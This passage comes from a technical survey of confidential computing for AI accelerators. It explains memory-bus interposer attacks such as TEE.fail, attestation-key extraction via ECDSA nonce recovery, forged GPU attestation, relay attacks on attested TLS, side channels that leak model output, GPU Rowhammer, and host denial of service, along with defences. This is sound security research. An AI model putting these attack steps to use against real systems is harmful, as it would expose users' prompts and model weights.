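| 3 | No | 8c1f… |
| 4 | No | 8c1f… |

The observer doesn't have the key but can tell that writes 1, 3 and 4 contain the same value. If the program always starts with "no", the observer can read every later answer. This leak is called a *ciphertext side channel*, and the list of known plaintext-ciphertext pairs is called a dictionary. The same value has a different ciphertext at another address, so the observer needs a separate dictionary for each address.

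A dictionary is practical only if a block has few possible values. A block that holds one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 has 2¹⁷ possible ciphertexts. If the program packs four tokens into the block, there are

(2¹⁷)⁴ = 2⁶⁸

possibilities, far too many to collect. A random 128-bit key is also out of reach, but the calculations that use a key often pass through steps with only a few possible values.

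Constant-time code, which AMD recommends as a defense against other side channels, doesn't prevent leaks through changes in ciphertext. Such code often writes a value back to memory whether or not it has changed, so that the timing and addresses stay the same, but the ciphertext changes only when the value does.

Some attacks don't need an interposer. HyperTheft extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels in 2024, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding and a similar restriction in Intel TDX block the host from reading ciphertext, but they can't stop someone from reading it off the wires.

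### From a memory socket to an attestation key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic on DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built their recording equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts and an outdated logic analyser, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The researchers attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors running SGX and TDX, and AMD Zen 5 processors running SEV-SNP. The attack requires both physical access and control of the host. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels, before it enables TDX or SGX, but the interposer can observe only one channel. The researchers therefore used their control of the host to place the data they wanted on that channel.

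#### One signature was enough

Intel's attestation depends on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small protected program that holds a key certified by Intel. The enclave signs with ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve signature method. For each signature, it generates a new secret number k and multiplies a public point on the curve by k.

To save time, the program splits k into short pieces and looks up a precomputed result for each one in a table. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has only 16 entries, and 64 lookups cover a 256-bit k. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts, used it to identify the entry the program looked up at each step, and reassembled k.

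The permanent private key d follows from k by simple algebra. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) mod n

Here h is a hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. If k is known, d is the only unknown left:

d = (s × k − h) × r⁻¹ mod n

A single signing operation was therefore enough to reveal the key. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's verification gave it the highest status, "UpToDate". With the key, the researchers could sign SGX or TDX reports for programs that ran outside any TEE. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. The post gives an attack time of about 15 minutes, while Schneier gives three.

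The result was more limited on AMD's processors. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a CVM, with Ciphertext Hiding available on the processor, but they didn't extract AMD's attestation key. Sakurai notes that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, which is why an interposer can reach them.

#### WireTap and Battering RAM

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Equipment cost | Main result |
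|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP also affected |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | About $1,000 | SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key for SGX and TDX; OpenSSL keys from a SEV-SNP CVM |

None of these attacks touches the GPU. WireTap works much like TEE.fail but targets SGX on older memory. Its developers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs programs on private data, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

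Battering RAM is an active attack that uses an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. Intel (2025) confirms that this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, also created such aliases, and KU Leuven says Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Processors can now check for aliases at boot, but Battering RAM's interposer passes that check and starts redirecting addresses afterwards.

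#### No repair for existing processors

Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted AMD's root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors without an interposer. They exploited a firmware flaw to run their own code on AMD's security processor, then used weak access controls to read the secret from the chip's fuses. A firmware update can't replace the secret because AMD burned it into the chip.

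### Why a stolen processor key breaks trust in the GPU

TEE.fail didn't break any of NVIDIA's keys. The researchers nevertheless ran GPU workloads outside a TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. This was possible because a customer's trust in the GPU rests on a chain that starts at the processor:

1. The GPU signs its report with its own key. A valid report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but not that the customer is connected to the computer containing it.
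2. Software in the CVM makes that connection. It checks the GPU's report, agrees on session keys with the GPU and passes the evidence to the customer.
3. The customer trusts this software because the processor's attestation report lists its measurements.
4. Someone with a stolen Intel attestation key can sign a report with the right measurements for a program that runs outside any TEE.
5. That program can present a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. Both reports now have valid signatures.
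6. The customer sends the prompt to a program under the attacker's control. The genuine GPU may never receive it.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in TDX. They used NVIDIA attestation from another computer as if it were their own. A tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a language-model interface then passed attestation while running without any TEE protection.

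Faster or better-encrypted links between processor and GPU wouldn't solve this problem. With TDISP, for example, the processor would still have to confirm that the link exists, and its report could be forged. CENSUS, a security company, tested attestation on Google Cloud confidential virtual machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. The core steps worked as expected, but the company criticised how much trust attestation concentrates in the vendors' signing keys.

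### A genuine report from an unknown place

Leaving physical security to the data centre makes sense only if the customer knows which data centre it is. Standard attestation identifies the hardware and software but not the location. According to the Ritual developer's post, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could run it on a TDX server in a basement and obtain an attestation report that looks like one from Google's cloud.

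#### Diverted connections

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses protocols that combine attestation with TLS. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate that names it and proves that it holds the matching private key. Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard replace the certificate with attestation evidence. The client then knows that the server runs the right software in a TEE, but not whose server it is.

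An attacker who controls the network can therefore redirect the connection to another server with the same software. If the attacker also has the attestation key of any one machine in the world, that server can be a fake outside any TEE. One compromised machine could undermine every connection that uses such a protocol. Sardar and colleagues established this by formal analysis, which checks a mathematical model of a protocol against every move an attacker could make. Sardar says in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (2026) that TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM have since put this redirection into practice.

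In a *relay attack*, a fake server forwards the attestation request to a genuine one and presents the answer as its own. The attacker needs the secret that ties the evidence to the connection, such as a temporary TLS key. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways to bind evidence to a connection, and none stopped relaying. *TLS and TEEs*, a response from the affected platform Cocos AI, lists Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the other vulnerable systems.

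Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replied that the flaw lies in one way of connecting attestation to TLS, not in the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the distinction is fair because a better protocol can prevent relaying without new chips. Sardar proposes attesting after the TLS connection is established and binding the evidence to that connection's keys. He knows of no attack on this method, though a formal proof is still in progress. TLSLatch, described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), also binds evidence to the current connection and keeps the separate check of the service's identity.

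That separate check is important when an attestation key has leaked. Anyone with the key can sign evidence for their own connection, so the forgery can't be detected by binding alone. A normal certificate would stop an outsider, who lacks the service's private key, but not a service operator who holds the certificate and has moved the work to a machine with an interposer.

#### Who vouches for the machine

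Several proposals add a statement about who controls the hardware. In most of them, an organisation signs the processor's unique number to confirm that the machine is in its care.

| Proposal | Who vouches | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD and a registered cloud company | Only for SEV-SNP, and in principle only for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
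| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | About 300 to 550 milliseconds per signed statement |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations with a shared register | Members must witness each machine in person |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | About 5 milliseconds per check |

The third proposal comes from *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The overhead figures come from Sakurai, who measured TEE Anchor on TDX and SGX machines in Google's and Microsoft's clouds. TEE Anchor's design also covers AMD's processors and Arm's confidential computing architecture, though he had only an emulator for Arm.

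TEE Anchor should work even if an attacker steals a key as in TEE.fail, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and that processor isn't on the organisation's list. The design fails if the attacker can reach a listed machine or extracted its key before the organisation bought it. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's identity when it is installed.

According to the Ritual developer, Microsoft Azure signs a statement that a CVM runs in its cloud, while Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines at the time of writing. Amazon signs attestation for its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way TDX and SEV-SNP do.

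These proposals all concern the processor, but they may be enough for the GPU as well, because a genuine CVM in a guarded building can check the GPU and agree on keys with it directly.

### Power and electromagnetic emissions

Switching a wire between 0 and 1 takes energy, so a chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it processes. The changing current also creates an electromagnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

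Researchers can extract a network's weights from such measurements by correlation. For each possible value of a weight, they predict how much electrical activity it should cause with known inputs, then compare the predictions with their recordings. The correct value should fit best. An eight-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and researchers can work through the weights one at a time.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises two main results on GPUs. BarraCUDA recovered weights of image-recognition networks from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices that has no confidential mode. Kraken extended weight extraction to Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern NVIDIA GPUs. It covers near-field measurements, taken with a probe close to the chip, and far-field measurements, taken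 from further away.

An attacker measuring near-field emissions would usually have to open the server. An operator can measure the whole server's power draw without a probe, but this total includes the draw of every component, so it is more likely to reveal when the server is busy than what a user typed.

#### Words from a Raspberry Pi

Alhalawani and colleagues tested whether emissions can reveal a language model's output. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer without a GPU TEE, and held a magnetic probe against the underside of the board, opposite the processor.

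The attack focused on the model's last step, which turns an internal list of 2,048 numbers into a score for each of 128,256 tokens. A neural network learned to identify the chosen word from 120,750 recordings of 50 mostly health-related words.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the generated word from the 50 known words | 97.2% |
| Find one of those words in the full vocabulary | 94.3% |
| Place a new word among the 100 likeliest tokens | 67.0% |
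| Place a new word among the five likeliest tokens | 0% |
| Recover the secret keyword in the prompt | 88.7% |

For new words, the attack narrows the possibilities but does not identify the word. A list of 100 candidates leaves about 6.6 of the original 17 bits of uncertainty, which context could reduce further.

In the test behind the last row, every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, so the output also contained the prompt's secret. The result is therefore less alarming than it looks, and it provides little evidence about long prompts whose details never appear in the output.

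The researchers also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz and using a signal from the device to mark where the relevant computation began. They expect other techniques to replace the signal and handle changing clock speeds. The attack also needs training data. Accuracy on the 50-word task was 66.1% with 100 recordings per word and 89.0% with 250.

They leave GPUs to future research because higher clock speeds and parallel work may make the signal harder to read. A data-centre GPU also mixes many users' prompts in one batch. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a data-centre GPU in confidential mode.

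#### Hiding the signal

Shielding weakens the emissions, and software can perform the multiplications in random order so that recordings no longer line up. Alhalawani and colleagues also suggest *masking*, which cryptographers have long used. The program splits a secret list of numbers h into two random-looking parts, a and b, that add up to h, and multiplies each part by the weights W:

W × h = W × a + W × b

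Masking splits h into two parts, and neither reveals h by itself. But the last step of Llama 3.2 1B needs about 263 million multiplications per token, and masking doubles that. Steps that don't simply add and multiply are harder to split. Masking h also leaves the weights unprotected. The researchers didn't measure the overhead of any of these defences.

### Reading HBM inside a working package

Nobody appears to have published a successful reading of live data from HBM inside a working accelerator package.

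HBM is harder to probe than DDR5 largely because of its wiring. A DDR5 module sits in a socket and has 64 data lines, and TEE.fail needed to observe only one of its channels. An H100 has 5,120 data lines to its HBM, all inside the package. An attacker would have to open the package, reach some of these tiny connections and record their signals at full speed while keeping the GPU running and cool.

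The attacker would gain more than on a DDR bus, because they wouldn't need a dictionary. But reading only a few lines would expose just fragments of each value, so a partial success might not be very useful.

The absence of a published attack is reasonable evidence that hobbyists cannot carry one out, but weaker evidence about a well-funded laboratory, which might not publish. Cost estimates can also become outdated, as they did when the cost of memory interposers fell from $170,000 to under $1,000.

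### What better memory protection would cost

#### Fresh randomness and integrity trees

Encrypting memory with a version number that changes on every write would make a dictionary of ciphertexts useless. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used such version numbers, but it protected far less memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

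The processor also has to detect replayed version numbers, for example with an integrity tree like the Merkle trees described earlier. Suppose each 64-byte node covers eight items below it. The tree then takes up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the protected memory, or roughly 150 GB for 1 TB. A tree for 512 MB has eight levels and one for 1 TB has twelve. If none of the nodes is in the cache, a single read of protected data can therefore require up to a dozen further reads. Accelerator designs such as MGX avoid much of this traffic.

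Memory authentication without fresh encryption protects against only some of these attacks. Intel's optional 28-bit authentication codes help against Battering RAM but not against WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read memory traffic.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes that the processor and memory modules authenticate each other and agree on a new key at every start. They use the key to encrypt the authentication codes on the bus, so an attacker can't replay old ones. This avoids a large integrity tree but requires new memory modules with cryptographic circuits and certificates. It wouldn't prevent a dictionary attack if the data were still encrypted deterministically.

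Programs can protect selected secrets on existing hardware by combining each value with a new random number before storing it. The program must store the random number too, which at least doubles the memory for those values. This is feasible for a few cryptographic keys, but doing it throughout a language-model service would mean rewriting most of the software.

#### Tamper detection and guarded sites

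A server can have sensors that erase its keys when someone opens the case. The sensors have to work continuously, because TEE.fail takes only minutes and an occasional inspection could miss it. They complicate maintenance, since replacing a faulty memory module would also erase the keys, and someone trustworthy would then have to set up the machine again.

The most practical protection today is a well-guarded building. The Ritual developer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An outsider is unlikely to get past them with an interposer, and an insider would probably need help and leave traces. Customers who want this protection depend on the few companies that can afford such sites. This dependence most affects blockchain networks that had let anyone join with a valid attestation report. Every network that published a response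 to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had further admission checks or added them.

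## Denial of service by the host and by other tenants

Guards can keep outsiders from attaching an interposer to a server, but they can't stop the operator from switching the server off. This justifies excluding a plain shutdown from the threat model, but it doesn't justify excluding selective interruptions or attacks by other customers.

### What the host can interrupt

The host can prevent a confidential workload from starting by withholding processor time or memory from the confidential virtual machine (CVM), or by giving the GPU to someone else. It can also block attestation and keep the GPU idle by dropping a few network packets, because it normally carries the verifier's connections to NVIDIA's services.

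Once the workload is running, the host can cut the power or the network, reset the GPU, or delay the answer on its way to the user. It can also stop a transfer by changing a single bit of ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which makes the authentication check fail. Gu and colleagues write that whoever controls the host can deny service "at will", and Schambach and colleagues call such attacks trivial for anyone who controls the infrastructure.

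Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. "The host never reads the prompt" is a safety property. A chip can enforce it without the host's help, because the chip can always respond to a problem by stopping. "The user receives an answer" is a liveness property. It requires electricity, processor time, memory and a network, none of which encryption can supply. The user also can't tell a hostile host from a broken cable, since no answer arrives in either case.

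### Stopping without disclosure

A confidential accelerator can instead guarantee that an interrupted workload reveals nothing. Tearing down the virtual machine or resetting the GPU destroys the session keys, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, so a host that recorded encrypted traffic can't decrypt it later.

The reset also has to wipe the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds plaintext. Gu and colleagues report that the wipe happens before the memory becomes visible on the system bus. If the memory became visible first, the host might have time to read the remaining data.

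A GPU reset also destroys the tenant's work, because nobody can recover the temporary keys. Long jobs therefore save copies of their progress, called checkpoints, to disk. Suppose a training job saves a checkpoint every hour, and the host resets the GPU 59 minutes after each restart. If restarting takes a minute, the machine is running 98% of the time, but the job never gets past its last checkpoint. The host may be able to time its resets well, because saving a checkpoint produces a burst of encrypted traffic.

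### When an interruption does more than stop the work

Selective interruptions may change a result or expose a secret, and confidential computing is supposed to prevent both.

| Action by the host | Possible effect | Demonstrated on a confidential GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power, network or GPU access | The work stops | Needs no special technique |
| Changing queue pointers | The GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands | No, but the pointers are exposed on the H100 |
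| Forcing a program to retry | The host gets more measurements of the same secret | No published test found |
| Restoring old saved data | The service forgets recent events | No, but a related attack worked on AMD processors |

#### Commands out of order

Gu and colleagues warn that a host that changes the H100's exposed queue pointers might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder management commands. The computation might then continue and produce a wrong result.

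The paper describes this attack as possible but does not carry it out, and it may be harder than it sounds. The GPU's copy engines reject repeated messages because their counters have already advanced. If the system processor does the same, a repeated or reordered command would fail authentication and the attack would only cause a crash. Testing altered pointers on an H100 in confidential mode would settle the question.

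The queue for the GPU's security processor also has exposed pointers, but the host can't add its own commands because they need valid signatures. The completion signals lack this protection, so a host could falsely signal that the GPU had finished wiping a block of memory, and the driver might then reuse the block too early. As long as one tenant has the whole GPU, the leftover data would belong to that tenant, so the harm should be limited.

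#### Unsafe fallbacks

A host can also exploit what a service does after a failure. If a service moves its model to the CPU whenever the GPU stops responding, the host can force that move and then attack the model through page faults, as SparSEEty did. Another service might use a second model to check answers for dangerous content but release them unchecked if that model is slow, so the host could disable the check by delaying one message. Developers can prevent both problems by making the service stop when a component fails, but this makes denial of service easier.

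#### Repeated restarts

Many programs automatically resend a request that fails. A host could repeatedly interrupt the service so that it processes the same prompt again, and take another measurement each time.

Random delays protect a prompt mainly because the host can time it only once. Forcing retries would let the host average out the noise. New session keys after each restart don't prevent this, because the timing doesn't depend on the keys. Limiting retries helps, because averaging over only three attempts reduces the error by a factor of just √3, or about 1.7.

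Forced retries would be a cruder use of the host's scheduling power than single-stepping.

#### Rollback

In a rollback attack, the host replaces saved data with an older, genuine copy. NVIDIA lists this attack as in scope. However, the counters that reject old messages are lost when a session ends, and a checkpoint on the host's disk has to outlast the session. An old checkpoint decrypts correctly and passes the same integrity check as the newest one.

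Suppose a service in a CVM locks an account after ten wrong guesses at a four-digit PIN. An attacker who controls the host makes nine guesses, restores the state saved before the first guess, and then tries nine more. The account never locks, and the attacker can try all 10,000 PINs in at most 1,112 rounds.

To prevent the host from supplying outdated saved data, a service can store the latest version number somewhere the host can't reset, such as with another operator, and check it before loading the data. If the host blocks that check, the service has to stay offline.

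CacheWarp, a related 2024 attack that Gu and colleagues cite, resets selected parts of a program's state on AMD processors with SEV.

### What NVIDIA promises between tenants

Unlike the host, a tenant has no access to the power switch, so hardware and software can do more to limit the damage it causes. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA and cloud companies try to prevent a malicious tenant from crashing the host, locking up the PCIe bus, or physically damaging the GPU or other equipment, any of which might make the GPU unusable for the next tenant.

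The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) should stop a malicious tenant from using its GPU to overwrite the host's memory or another tenant's. NVIDIA also prevents software on the server from gaining permanent administrative access to the GPU.

The white paper reports no tests of these protections. The closest published evidence comes from attacks on GPU memory, all on cards without confidential mode.

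### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds for the GDDR6 memory on many graphics cards. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If it opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This is called *Rowhammer*, and it lets a program change data that it has no permission to access.

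Modern memory chips track which rows a program opens most often and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also opening many decoy rows, which overload the tracker.

#### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. The target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, with its error correction switched off. The attack produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks, but a single flip could ruin a model.

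This is because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format FP16, five bits hold an exponent. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

2¹⁶ = 65,536.

A single bit flip can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.02%. Two of the four flips the researchers tried on models changed less important bits and made almost no difference.

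The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker had to get the victim's data placed in a vulnerable part of memory, and could do this because the memory manager immediately gave the victim memory that the attacker had just released.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stops this version of the attack by storing extra bits that let the GPU correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA advised customers to make sure ECC was on, including on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

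#### GPUThor

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team and a fourth researcher, showed that ECC was not enough. Its attack opened the target rows much more often than the decoys, whereas earlier attacks had mostly opened both equally often. With ECC off, it produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and 377,000 per gigabyte on an RTX A5000.

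With more bit flips, an attacker can find a useful one faster. The attack used these flips to corrupt the tables that control which memory a program can access. On an A6000 with ECC off, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes instead of 21.9 hours.

They could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch it on. The effect depended on how many bits flipped in the same 16-byte group:

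| Flipped bits | What ECC does | Result on the A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects it | Programs continue normally |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it | All programs stop and the GPU needs a reset |
| Three | Can mistake the error for a single flip and change a fourth bit | Programs continue with wrong data |

The researchers found 94 double errors and one triple error, about one crash per hour of attack. They cite a typical recovery time of 0.3 hours for a cloud server. With 23.5 crashes per day of attack, or one every 1.02 hours, the share of time lost is

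0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%,

or about five and a half hours a day. ECC therefore turns most uncorrectable corruption into a crash. This is usually better than a wrong result, but it gives a malicious program a way to stop everyone else on the card.

Programs also keep running for about 10 milliseconds after a double error, which is long enough to use the corrupted data before the crash. Lin and colleagues gained root access, meaning full control of the host, with ECC on. Their double-error attack required the host's IOMMU to be off, but their triple-error attack worked with it on. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack worked on all four cards, but Lin and colleagues demonstrate it only on the A6000.

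An attack can also affect later customers, because the GPU permanently replaces any row that has a double error and each section of memory has only eight spare rows. An attack on an A6000 caused nine such errors in less than 18 hours, after which the GPU marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty. NVIDIA says it works with cloud companies to prevent similar harm.

Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encounters it, so other programs can keep running. They still use a similar level of error correction, and Lin and colleagues warn that triple errors could get past it.

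According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026 and now recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, monitoring memory errors, and using data-centre GPUs where security matters more. A new driver can't fully fix the problem because the fault is in the memory chips.

#### HBM and confidential mode

These attacks have not flipped any bits in a GPU's HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100 and GPUThor on an A30, but the chips may still be vulnerable to other patterns. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2, an older version, needed about 20,000 row openings to flip a bit, compared with 12,300 to 15,800 for the GDDR6 cards in the GPUThor study.

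*ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect in four HBM2 chips. Disturbing the memory for one to four seconds without refreshing it caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many errors as leaving it idle. A working GPU refreshes its memory far more often, so this is evidence of a physical weakness but not of a practical attack. The HBM3 in an H100 also has error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single-bit flips from both researchers and programs.

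Confidential mode gives each GPU to one tenant, which removes the usual victim, another tenant on the same GPU. GPUHammer expects this to prevent tampering between tenants but leaves tests of confidential mode to future work. A tenant's own workload could still contain an attacker, for example if an AI agent downloads and runs a malicious program on the GPU. A malicious tenant might also use up the spare rows before the next customer arrives.

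Attestation and link encryption would not detect a flipped weight, because neither checks a model already in HBM. The tenant depends mainly on ECC to catch the error.

### Services that can't simply stop

For many customers, a crash without a leak is acceptable. A company that summarises contracts can run the job again, but a hospital monitoring patients with a model may not have time. NVIDIA's white paper ends with a notice that the company's products are not designed or warranted for medical, aircraft or life-support equipment, or for other uses where a failure could reasonably lead to injury or death. A safety-critical service therefore needs a way to stay safe without the GPU, such as an alarm that calls a nurse when the model stops responding.

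#### When the operator is the party under inspection

A cloud company normally wants to keep its customers' workloads running because it loses money when they stop. This incentive disappears if regulators or foreign governments use accelerator TEEs to check the operator. For example, a chip might report how much computing it has used to train a model, or run only within agreed limits. An operator that wants to break the rules would benefit from blocking its reports.

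With current GPUs, the operator can leave confidential mode off. On the H100, the mode is a stored setting that takes effect at the next reset. Attestation can show that a particular GPU is in the right mode, but it provides no information about GPUs that never send a report. Inspectors would need an independent count of the operator's chips to notice that some were missing.

If a chip only reports its activity, the operator can also disconnect it from the network and keep computing. A chip that stops unless it regularly receives a new signed permit is harder to evade, because blocking the permits stops the operator's own work.

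The permit could cover a fixed number of operations instead of a period of time, so that the operator would gain nothing by tampering with the clock. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a chip would use up a permit for 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. The chip would have to keep its count through power cuts and resets. Otherwise, the operator could restore an old count and use the same permit again. NVIDIA's white paper does not describe such permits for Hopper or Blackwell.

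Permits also create a new way to deny service. If the issuer's servers failed, or if the issuer refused to renew permits during a political dispute, every chip that depended on those permits would stop. Longer permits would make this less likely but would give a dishonest operator more time before its chips stopped.

### Detecting and surviving interruptions

#### Several operators

A customer can run the same service with several operators. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three are unavailable together only

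0.01³ = 0.000001

of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Real failures are less independent. All three might depend on NVIDIA's attestation service, for example, or install the same faulty driver.

Using more operators also exposes the data to more hosts. If each of three hosts has a 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is almost 3%. The customer can reduce this risk by sending prompts to a backup only when the main service fails, but a hostile operator could then make the main service fail so that the prompts go to a backup.

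#### Signed heartbeats

A *heartbeat* is a short message that a program sends regularly to show that it is still running. The customer sends a new random number each time, and the program signs it with a key the host can't access. The host can't forge a reply or reuse an old one, but it can block replies.

A heartbeat should also show progress, because otherwise the host could let the heartbeats through and block the workload. The signed message might include the number of completed requests or a hash of the latest checkpoint.

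#### Deadlines

The customer has to decide how long a silence counts as a failure. Suppose a heartbeat is sent every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. Raising an alarm after one missing heartbeat would cause about 14 false alarms a day. Requiring three missing heartbeats in a row would reduce this to about one every two years, but delay the response by a few minutes.

A missed deadline should trigger the backup in a safety-critical service, and might trigger a visit in an inspection scheme. Inspectors could also limit the total time per month that a chip goes without reporting. Otherwise, if they accepted any gap shorter than seven days, an operator could send nothing for six days, report on the seventh and repeat, leaving the chip unmonitored 86% of the time without missing a deadline.

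#### Contracts

A contract can require refunds or penalties for interruptions, which gives the operator a reason to avoid them. It should measure completed work rather than uptime, because a job may make no progress even on a machine that is running 98% of the time, as in the checkpoint example.

Proving who caused an interruption is harder. Signed heartbeats prove that the service was running when they arrived, but a missing heartbeat doesn't show whether the host blocked it, the network lost it or the customer discarded it. The contract can avoid this dispute by making the operator responsible for every missed deadline and sending the heartbeats to a third party that both sides trust. An inspection agreement can do the same, but a fine won't deter an operator that gains more from hiding its work, so the agreement would also need to give inspectors access to the building when the heartbeats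 stop.

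## What protection remains against each kind of attacker

Heartbeats and contracts help when a service stops. What a running service can keep secret depends on who is attacking it.

With confidential mode off, Asad and Grunseid copied data to a B200 at 51.6 GB per second. At that speed, an administrator could copy the contents of an 80 GB GPU in under two seconds. Confidential mode blocks direct reads, encrypts the link and lets customers detect altered firmware. The known ways around it are slower and require either skill or physical access to the server. For example, TDXRay takes hours of preparation, and TEE.fail requires an interposer.

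### An outsider who breaks into the host

An intruder who takes over the hypervisor has the same powers as the hostile host in the threat models. The intruder can't read the CVM's memory, the GPU's memory or the traffic between them. But the TDXRay and SparSEEty attacks need only this access, so prompts can leak from the CPU, and so can answers if some of the model's layers run there. The host can also measure an answer's length, which may reveal a refusal, though nobody appears to have tested this from the host of a confidential GPU.

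Model weights are safer. HyperTheft relied on ciphertexts that Intel TDX and AMD's newer processors hide from the host, and no published attack has recovered weights from a confidential GPU's own memory.

Software flaws can remove all protection. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that let the host fully compromise a CVM and four that leaked the TDX module's own memory. New features, such as moving a running CVM to another server, had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. Intel has fixed all five flaws, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

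A service built on TEEs can introduce its own flaws. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages in CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs. Before launch, its attestation reports contained nothing unique to the user's connection. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one CVM and stole its report and TLS keys could have impersonated the service indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from the user's side of each connection, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.

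### A single dishonest administrator

An administrator has the same technical powers as the intruder, has a legitimate login, and sometimes helps write the software inside the CVM. Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may be malicious.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could have happened at Meta. An engineer replaces the program that starts the CVM with a version that checks only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values (2³²), so the engineer can generate malicious files until one passes. Attestation still succeeds because Meta has unknowingly approved and published the altered program's measurement. Meta has since automated its builds and now verifies where each binary comes from. Hess and colleagues also recommend that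 people from two separate teams approve every new measurement.

Such rules work well against one dishonest employee. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the service that Google uses for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The reviewers expect it to protect users well from malicious insiders. Their main reservation is that even a lone insider might use timing to link a request to a user.

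### Another tenant

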